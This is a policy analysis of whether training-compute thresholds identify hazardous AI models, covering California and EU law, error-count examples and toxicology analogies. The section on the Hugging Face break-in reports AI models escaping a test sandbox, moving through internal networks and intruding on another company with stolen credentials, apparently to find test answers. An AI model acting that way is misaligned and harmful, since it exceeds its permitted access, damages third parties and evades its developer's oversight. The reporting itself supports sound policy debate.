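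Modern models gain less from distillation across a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the saving in training compute at several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. Olmo 3, for instance, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of the method. The saving can be far larger on narrow tests. When the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the Qwen models reached mathematics scores that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more pre-training.

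The distillation itself takes very little compute. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1.

Smaller students keep some skills better than others. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 94.3% and the 1.5-billion-parameter student still scored 83.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 62.1% to 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model may therefore keep a hazardous ability that depends on a practised procedure but lose one that depends on wide knowledge, though nobody seems to have tested this on dangerous tasks.

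Distillation mostly spreads abilities that some larger model already has. It therefore makes training compute a less reliable guide to hazard for models behind the frontier than for frontier models.

### After the main training run

Heim and Koessler estimated that later training and other improvements are worth 5 to 20 times more compute, but their estimate predates reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer. In 2025 Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models improved on GPQA and MATH by about as much as they would have with 10 times more training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the improvement from reasoning models as matching the improvement from the Transformer on some benchmarks.

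GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training for a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set a threshold about an order of magnitude lower than they otherwise would, to leave room for later improvements. Reasoning alone would have used up that margin on some tests. They also expected that such improvements wouldn't let a model skip several generations of scaling, and that some would work better on larger models.

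A reasoning model can also spend more computation on each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this improves a model after training, so it doesn't add to training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on Scher's benchmark index when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it didn't. A regulator looking only at training compute would miss this difference, even though what an attacker can get from the model depends partly on how much they are willing to pay per question.

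Tools and agent software also make a model more capable. A model that can run code can test its programs and fix them, and software that splits a long job into steps and keeps notes stops the model from losing its place. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed such improvements, along with better prompting and fine-tuning, and estimated that a single one usually helped as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. These factors can't simply be multiplied together, because a model that already checks its work by reasoning may gain less from a tool that checks it again.

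### Cheaper to use

The price of using AI, a separate quantity, is also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI analysis (Roodman and Bye, 2026), estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A score of 75% on GPQA cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

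Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies cut their margins, and investors may be covering some of the cost, so the compute needed to train a model to that standard may have fallen less than 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, after removing the effects of hardware and looking only at open models to remove the effects of competition. That is close to the older estimate for pre-training.

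Lower prices matter for harm because they let an attacker make more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success. At a thirteenth of the price, the same budget covers 130 attempts, which raises that chance to 73%.

Developers sometimes use more training compute to make a model cheaper to run, by training a small model for much longer than its size would normally justify. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using this method and distillation to cut the computation per answer tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. If two models are equally capable, the one with more training compute may just be cheaper to run.

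### Safeguards and access

Safeguards and access are part of exposure, so strictly speaking they change a model's risk but not its hazard. Training compute is the same whether a developer offers the model to a few vetted customers or publishes its parameters for anyone to download, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts the added harm from hacking more than 400 times higher in the second case. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards.

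Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The best that fit on a home computer's graphics card trail by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a downloadable model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those were general benchmarks, so they don't show that Amodei was wrong about hacking.

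### Specialised biological models

Some models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and can predict a protein's structure or propose a new one. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took an estimated 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train.

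The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models, a thousandth of its general threshold. It was never clear that this was the right number or that compute was the right measure. Heim and Koessler say that a threshold for one field makes sense only if hazard in that field rises strongly with compute. They found little research on how biological language models or narrow tools such as AlphaFold 2 improve with scale, and note that data quality matters much more for the narrow tools than for general-purpose models. They also ask how many people a low threshold would cover. At the rental prices they assume, 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

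A model's hazard can depend heavily on its training data, as with Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is above the order's biological threshold and the EU's lowest general threshold, but below all the other general thresholds. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so that the model would be of little use for designing such viruses. Including those genomes would have made the model more hazardous with almost no change in compute.

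### Measuring against the largest run

The developer with the most compute can use better methods too. If those methods make every training run ten times as effective, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Relative scale could therefore remain informative after absolute compute figures are out of date. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that would move automatically, either matching the largest training run so far or staying one order of magnitude below it.

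Algorithmic advances may favor developers with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25, which would widen the leader's advantage. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Ho doubts that smaller companies can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, even with distillation, because larger companies can copy good ideas too.

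Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough test. The table compares GPT-4 with ten later models whose training compute Epoch AI has estimated.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 |
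| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | 145 |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 141 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

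Absolute scale is a poor proxy when comparing models from different years. Seven of the later models used less compute than the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, yet each scored at least about 15 points higher than GPT-4, which exceeded it. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is 8 points.

Comparing models by relative scale works only a little better. Among the ten later models, the rank correlation between compute and score is 0.41, and chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 but scored only one point higher. Ho thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, but a regulator who looked only at compute would have judged it by far the most capable of the ten.

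GPT-4.5, another very large model, also disappointed. An Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

The test may understate the correlation with relative scale because it leaves out most of the strongest closed models, such as GPT-5.5, which scored 158. Epoch AI has no compute estimates for them. Their developers have far more compute than the Chinese companies that trained most of the models in the table. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If that money went into larger training runs, including those models would strengthen the correlation. Even so, the spending has bought a lead of about four months over downloadable models.

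A moving threshold also has a drawback when the concern is a particular danger. The largest training runs have been growing about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a threshold tied to them would rise at that rate while the compute needed for any fixed ability fell 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The gap would therefore widen 15-fold to 300-fold a year. The threshold would still cover the models most likely to have new dangerous abilities, but would soon stop covering models that had acquired older ones. Heim and Koessler point out that this matters less if society has learned to cope with those abilities by then, for example by fixing the software flaws an older model could exploit.

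## How well do compute thresholds pick out hazardous models?

A compute threshold works like a medical screening test. Regulators examine the models above the threshold and mostly leave the rest alone. A false alarm is a harmless model above the threshold, and a miss is a hazardous model below it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Whether 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is the better threshold therefore depends on how many misses and false alarms each produces and how serious those errors are.

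### A worked example

Hazard comes in degrees, but to count a compute threshold's errors we need a cutoff for "hazardous". Suppose a model counts as hazardous if it can take over a well-defended company network or give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Suppose also that in one year developers release 200 models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP, and that 20 of them are hazardous. The numbers in the next two tables are illustrative.

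| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Hazardous models | Hazardous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 140 | 4 | 3% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Above 10^26 | 12 | 8 | 67% |

Three possible thresholds would then perform as follows.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models flagged | Hazardous models caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 10^25 | 60 | 16 | 4 | 44 |
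| 10^24 | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |

Most models above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP are hazardous, but the threshold misses 12 of the 20 hazardous models. Lowering it to 10^25 catches eight more and adds 40 false alarms, or five for each extra model caught. Lowering it again to 10^24 catches the last four and adds 34 false alarms for each.

If a false alarm costs a developer $2 million in testing and paperwork, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 is worthwhile when a miss costs more than $10 million. Lowering it further to 10^24 is worthwhile only when a miss costs more than $68 million. A miss costs much less than a disaster, because most hazardous models never cause one and an examination may not prevent it. For example, if a hazardous model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and examining it would halve that chance, then missing it costs $50 million on average, which makes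 10^25 the best of the three thresholds.

The answer changes if the threshold is a ceiling that bans every model above it. Suppose banning a harmless model costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, and banning a hazardous one prevents $100 million of harm on average. Even at 10^26, the ban would prevent $800 million of harm but lose $4 billion of benefits. The same error counts can therefore justify a filter at 10^25 but not a ceiling at any of the three levels.

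The choice between two compute thresholds depends only on the models that fall between them. If a false alarm costs $2 million and a miss costs $50 million, the lower threshold is better when more than about 4% of those models are hazardous (2 / 52). So choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP requires an estimate of the share of hazardous models in that range, and the strong correlation between compute and capability from GPT-2 to the present doesn't provide one.

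Epoch AI's figures for ten models released between July 2025 and January 2026 allow a small test, with a capability score of at least 146 standing in for hazard. Six of the ten reached that score. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP catches only one of these, Grok 4, with no false alarms. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP also catches GPT-5, but it raises one false alarm (Qwen3-Max) and misses the other four, all of which are downloadable. Two of the three models above 10^25 scored at least 146, and so did four of the seven below it, so the threshold hardly separated the high-scoring models from the rest.

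The compute threshold does better when the score cutoff is higher. At 150 points, only GPT-5 qualifies, and it is above the 10^25 threshold. The sample also leaves out most of the strongest closed models, whose developers probably used more compute. The test therefore suggests that compute is poor at sorting the models just behind the leaders, but it can't show how well compute picks out the leaders.

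### How many models are above each line?

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models it believed were trained with over 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, who had announced about two such models a month during 2024. In 2025, Epoch AI separately projected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would then roughly double the number of models covered. The proportional difference was far larger in mid-2025, when only a handful of models had passed 10^26. It shrinks as the largest training runs grow, because a larger share of the models above the lower threshold also pass the higher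 one.

The same forecast included a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. The median estimate was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff might prefer that steady number, although the threshold would rise with the largest training run and so would not stay tied to any particular danger.

All these counts rely on guesses about the leading developers, which rarely publish their training compute. An outsider typically estimates how many chips a company used and for how long, then multiplies by the chips' speed. That speed depends on whether the developer trained with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones. Nvidia's Rubin chips, for example, run 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast. The same chips running for the same time could therefore perform 3 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit or 1.3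 × 10^26 in 8-bit, so an outsider who doesn't know the format can easily put a model on the wrong side of California's threshold.

### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had pushed the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社) reported this as a company statement in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026). According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), many of the models used considerably less, and McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after pre-training. California also counts this later training, so the models would fall below the state's threshold by its own counting method.

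This is the best evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses models at or near the frontier, because it comes from someone who knows the real figures, but it is a summary and gives no number for any particular model. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of companies' training runs, guesses in the same discussion that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below the threshold. He thinks that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. He had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models, which wrongly put them above the threshold.

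A model that advances the frontier isn't necessarily hazardous, but Opus 4.5, which is on Nesov's list, fell just short of Anthropic's warning level for help with biological protocols. If Nesov is right, a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted Opus 4.5 but covered Mythos Preview, which was far better at hacking than earlier models. The higher threshold may therefore cover the models that make the largest leaps but miss others that are only slightly less capable.

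When a threshold misses a hazardous model, the legal effect depends on what else the developer has trained. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer if it trains a single model using more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Anthropic would not have to publish this report for a Claude model below the threshold, although it has routinely published safety assessments. A company that kept all of its models below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable the models were.

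The threshold may also miss more models over time as training becomes more efficient. Nesov considers the case in which Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the training methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient. A developer could then reach Fable 5's level with about 10^26 FLOP, which is the American threshold, and another modest efficiency gain would bring the compute needed below it.

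Missing a hazardous model would do more damage to an international agreement than to a transparency law. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal under which governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Publication is safe only if nobody can use the advances on an unmonitored cluster. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner and a secret project becomes easier. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which could be more than most Claude models used.

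### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and tools (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks, and had confined them to an isolated network whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages.

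The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's internal network to a computer with internet access. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods, in a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions over a few hours. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's statement followed on 21 July, according to a California State Assembly hearing paper.

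California's law didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's explanation, which was that the hack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold concerns the seriousness of an incident and has nothing to do with compute. A "critical safety incident" under the law is one of the following:

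- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was killed or hurt at Hugging Face, and nobody has suggested damage near $1 billion. The provision on deception comes closest to applying, since the models did get around OpenAI's controls. But it excludes tests that developers design to bring out such behaviour, and KQED reads the law as excluding OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking and did not ask the models to escape. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would still have had to show the higher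 catastrophic risk.

The definition of an incident was therefore enough to exclude the hack, whatever the models' training compute. The compute threshold might also have excluded it, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 was 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold, and OpenAI could have built GPT-5.6 Sol without a much larger training run.

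*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's request that the law cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This change would cover the Hugging Face hack if the missing compute figure for the models is above 10^26 operations. Otherwise, California would also have to lower the compute threshold. Lowering the threshold without widening the definition would not have helped in this case.

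SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also set its threshold at 10^26 but required that training had cost more than $100 million, so its scale test was slightly harder to meet than SB 53's. But its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. That wording would have given the state a much better case for demanding a report. According to Pho, the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, now says the narrower law, SB 53, was a mistake, although he told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong.

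California is considering a broader law. Its November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed what the state calls dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, this means a compute threshold would no longer decide who must meet the basic standards, though it could still decide who faces the stricter ones.

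### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler think that training compute is a crude measure but still the best single one for a first look at a model, because every rival measure lacks at least one of its practical advantages. Regulators would use it to choose which models to test, then base burdensome duties on the test results. Many false alarms are acceptable under this approach, because each one leads only to a round of testing.

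Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly after the SB 1047 veto, argues that judging each model by its real dangers, as critics of thresholds want, would require expensive tests on every new model, which small companies would find hardest to afford. Counting users or observed effects doesn't solve the problem, because those numbers are available only after release. In the worked example, exempting models below 10^25 FLOP saves the developers of 136 harmless models about $272 million a year but also exempts four hazardous ones.

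This is a good argument for having some filter, and neither the counts nor the misses refute it, though it now supports a high threshold less strongly. The article relied on the observation that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was fair in 2024, but McCandlish's disclosure shows that by 2026 it no longer held for several Claude models. The article suggests counting reinforcement learning too if training compute becomes a worse guide, but the Claude figure already includes that.

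Its plan for updating the threshold also has a flaw. Regulators would set the threshold just above GPT-4, test the next generation, and raise it if they found nothing dangerous. But finding nothing dangerous at 5 × 10^25 FLOP applies only to models built with that year's methods. A later model with the same compute could be much more capable, and the raised threshold would exempt it from testing. Heim and Koessler themselves advised leaving a margin of about a factor of ten for later improvements. Someone who accepts their case for a filter should therefore prefer a threshold of 10^25 FLOP over one of 10^26, or perhaps an even lower threshold.

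### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab at the time, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that lawmakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Smaller models kept overtaking larger ones, and better data or further training could greatly improve a model with little extra compute. She also noted that no model then in use exceeded 10^26, so the American order addressed only unproven dangers at larger scales and not the harms of existing systems.

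Events since then have supported her on the pace of change. A threshold above every model on the market in 2024 was, by 2026, too high to catch some frontier models. Her point about existing harms is weaker as an objection to compute thresholds, because a threshold for catastrophic dangers can be useful even if it does nothing about biased or defamatory output, which other laws can address. The bet on larger scales also looks better than it did when she wrote, since the models that have taken over AISI's test networks came out later. But it is still unclear how much of their improvement came from scale, which was her main complaint.

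Hooker didn't conclude that compute is useless, but if governments insist on using it, she recommends a threshold that moves with the field, such as one covering a top percentile of models, combined with other measures of risk. A threshold set relative to the largest training run could well still have missed some of Anthropic's models, since many of them used considerably less than 10^26. If the largest run was Grok 4's, speculatively estimated at 5 × 10^26, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25. It would cover a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 but miss one trained with 3 × 10^25.

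Newsom made a similar objection in his veto message, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The legislators seem to have shared his doubt. They accept, in a finding reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

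### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, attacked it on X, saying that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November he argued that leading models use about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

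The point about fixed costs is sound, because testing adds proportionally less to the cost of larger runs. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so $2 million of testing would add 29%. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, it would add 3%. A fixed compute threshold also covers companies with smaller budgets as computing gets cheaper. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, the 10^25 FLOP run will cost about $1.9 million in five years.

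His other figures hold up less well. Some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26, less than ten times the proposed line, so a hundredfold gap overstates how far models near 10^25 are behind the frontier. The line is also far from covering "most of Silicon Valley" if that means companies that train their own models from scratch, since only 12 developers worldwide had passed 10^25 by mid-2025. Even the upper end of Kumar and Manning's forecast is about 300 models by the end of 2028, and many of those will come from the same few companies.

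Sacks's argument would be stronger if the bill counted the original training run against anyone who later modifies the model. Thousands of startups fine-tune large downloadable models, and such a rule could classify them all as frontier developers even though they hadn't trained a large model themselves. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A federal law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need a similar rule.

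Anthropic wants the lower threshold to apply to large developers. In 2025 it suggested limiting transparency duties to companies with, for example, about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment. A condition like that would address most of Sacks's objection, because it would exempt a startup with a $7 million training run. The lower threshold also fits Anthropic's disclosure, because at 10^25 it would cover at least some of the Claude models that California's threshold misses. As a large company, Anthropic has an interest in rules that its competitors find harder to meet, but this proposal would regulate more of its own models.

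A size condition reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose that in the worked example it exempts half of the harmless models above 10^25 operations and a quarter of the hazardous ones. False alarms fall from 44 to 22, and misses rise from four to eight. At $2 million per false alarm and $50 million per miss, the exemption saves $44 million but costs $200 million. If compliance costs a small company $10 million, perhaps because it delays the company's only product, the exemption saves $220 million and is just worthwhile. So Sacks's argument can succeed, but only if the burden on each small developer is several times the normal cost of a round of testing. That burden depends at least as much on the duties in the bill as on the number of operations.

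### Finding the misses

Neither side has the most useful figure, which is the share of models between 10^25 and 10^26 that are hazardous. American law makes that figure hard to obtain. Developers must report to the states on models above 10^26, so a hazardous model below that threshold comes to light only if its developer volunteers the information or something goes wrong. Medical researchers have the same problem when they give a definitive test only to patients who screened positive. They learn how many of those results were false alarms but not how many sick patients the screening missed.

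The gap is especially awkward for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. It also treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape California's approach for years. If the law collects evidence only on the largest models, policymakers can't use that evidence to tell whether its threshold is in the right place.

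A regulator could estimate the share of hazardous models below the line by testing a random sample, at public expense so that small developers lose little. If the true share were 17%, as in the worked example, a sample of 20 would contain at least one hazardous model 97% of the time. At $2 million each, the tests would cost $40 million, less than the assumed cost of a single miss. The regulator would need more tests to be 95% confident that the share was below 4%, the break-even point for the lower line: about 75 in a row without finding a hazardous model.

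## How should duties and release decisions be triggered?

Even a well-funded sampling programme would need time to show how many models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are hazardous. Meanwhile, legislators have to write rules and developers have to decide what to release, and each dose-response curve would support different choices.

### What each curve would recommend

If hazard rose in proportion to compute, as in the simplest form of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, duties should rise gradually with compute and no model would be fully exempt. A regulator could, for example, require every developer to spend 5% of its training costs on safety tests. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assume, that would be about $35,000 for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, $350,000 for 10^25 and $3.5 million for 10^26.

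If models below some scale added no hazard, testing them would waste money, and a single scale cutoff would be enough. The regulator would set the cutoff well below the scale at which hazard is estimated to begin, to allow for error. If small models prevented more harm than they caused, delaying them would do harm, so the regulator would have to weigh the lost benefits against the harm avoided. That is hard to do because no study has compared small models with no model.

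Under British guidance on carcinogens, two chemicals that cause the same tumours in rats can fall under different rules, depending on the assumed dose-response curve. *Points of Departure and Potency Estimates*, from the government's Committee on Carcinogenicity (COC), recommends keeping exposure as low as reasonably practical when a chemical causes cancer by damaging genes. When a chemical causes cancer in some other way, the committee recommends calculating a guidance value and keeping exposure below it.

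Nobody knows the shape of the curve for AI, and it probably differs between fraud, hacking and biology. Cheap, reversible duties are therefore a better choice than expensive ones, because a mistake does little harm whichever curve is right. Toxicologists have also found ways to make decisions while the curve's shape is still disputed.

### Margins for what nobody knows

The simplest is the uncertainty factor. The usual factor of 100 is 10 in case people are more sensitive than laboratory animals, multiplied by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Severe harm can justify a larger factor. *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* deals with malformations of the head and face. EU governments set a general target of 100 for the combined margin, but because these malformations are so serious, they also had the assessors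 check whether the margin reached 500.

The *margin of exposure* is the dose that produces a given effect in a study, divided by the dose people actually receive. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adopted it in 2005 for substances in food that both damage DNA and cause cancer. Until then, the advice was to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which gave officials no way to decide what to tackle first, as Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach*.

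Take a chemical whose benchmark dose has a lower limit of 25 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. If people eat 0.005 mg per kilogram per day, the margin is 5,000. If they eat 0.0005 mg, it is 50,000. EFSA regards a margin of at least 10,000 as a low concern. It multiplies the usual factor of 100 by another 100 to allow for differences in how well people repair DNA and for the tumours that already occur at the benchmark dose. If risk falls in a straight line to zero with dose, a margin of 10,000 means a cancer risk of one in 100,000, but if there is a threshold, the risk may be zero. Officials can rank chemicals by their margins without knowing whether a threshold exists. The British guidance *Risk characterisation methods* sorts margins into bands to do this, but recommends keeping exposure as low as practical in every band.

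Both methods need test results for the chemical in question. The *threshold of toxicological concern* is for chemicals with little test data. According to *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019), toxicologists sorted 613 well-studied chemicals into three classes by structure. For each class, they took the 5th percentile of the no-effect doses and divided it by 100. They derived separate values for two groups of more dangerous chemicals.

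| Type of chemical | Daily intake of low concern (micrograms per kg of body weight) |
|---|---|
| Class I: simple structure, easily broken down | 30 |
| Class II: in between | 9 |
| Class III: structure gives no presumption of safety | 1.5 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates (used in many pesticides) | 0.3 |
| Likely to damage DNA | 0.0025 |

The values span a 12,000-fold range, and an assessor can choose among them based on a chemical's structure. If intake exceeds the value, someone has to assess the chemical another way, but it isn't necessarily dangerous. The method has exceptions, such as carcinogens that are worrying even below the lowest value. *Identification of the substances from the Carcinogenic Potency Database (CPDB)* (2016), by an EFSA panel, concerns these carcinogens.

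A compute threshold could have a similar basis. Regulators would list the models that testers had found hazardous, find the training compute that only 5% of them fell below, and divide it by a safety margin. They would set a lower threshold for models trained on riskier data, as the 2023 US executive order did for biological sequences. But almost nobody looks for hazardous models at low compute, so the list would leave out the ones that matter most.

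The margin would also expire, because AI methods improve while the difference between rats and people stays the same. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, a 100-fold margin lasts about four years. At 10-fold a year it lasts two years, and at 60-fold a little over one. A law with such a margin would therefore need a deadline for resetting it.

### How REACH uses tonnage

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, comes closest to a compute threshold, because the amount of testing a company must do depends on an easily counted quantity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) sets bands at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. The table lists the main tests that each band adds to those before it, drawing on *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* (Botham, Cronin and colleagues, 2023).

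| Tonnes a year | Main tests added |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | None |
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation, allergy, mutations in bacteria, a single large dose |
| 10 to 100 | Mutations in mammalian cells, 28 days of repeated doses, a first screen for effects on reproduction |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90 days of repeated doses, effects on the unborn in one species |
| Over 1,000 | Effects on the unborn in a second species, a full reproductive study, and long-term and cancer studies if earlier results call for them |

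Tonnage alone doesn't ban anything. The test results determine a chemical's hazard class and warning label, and help authorities decide whether to restrict it.

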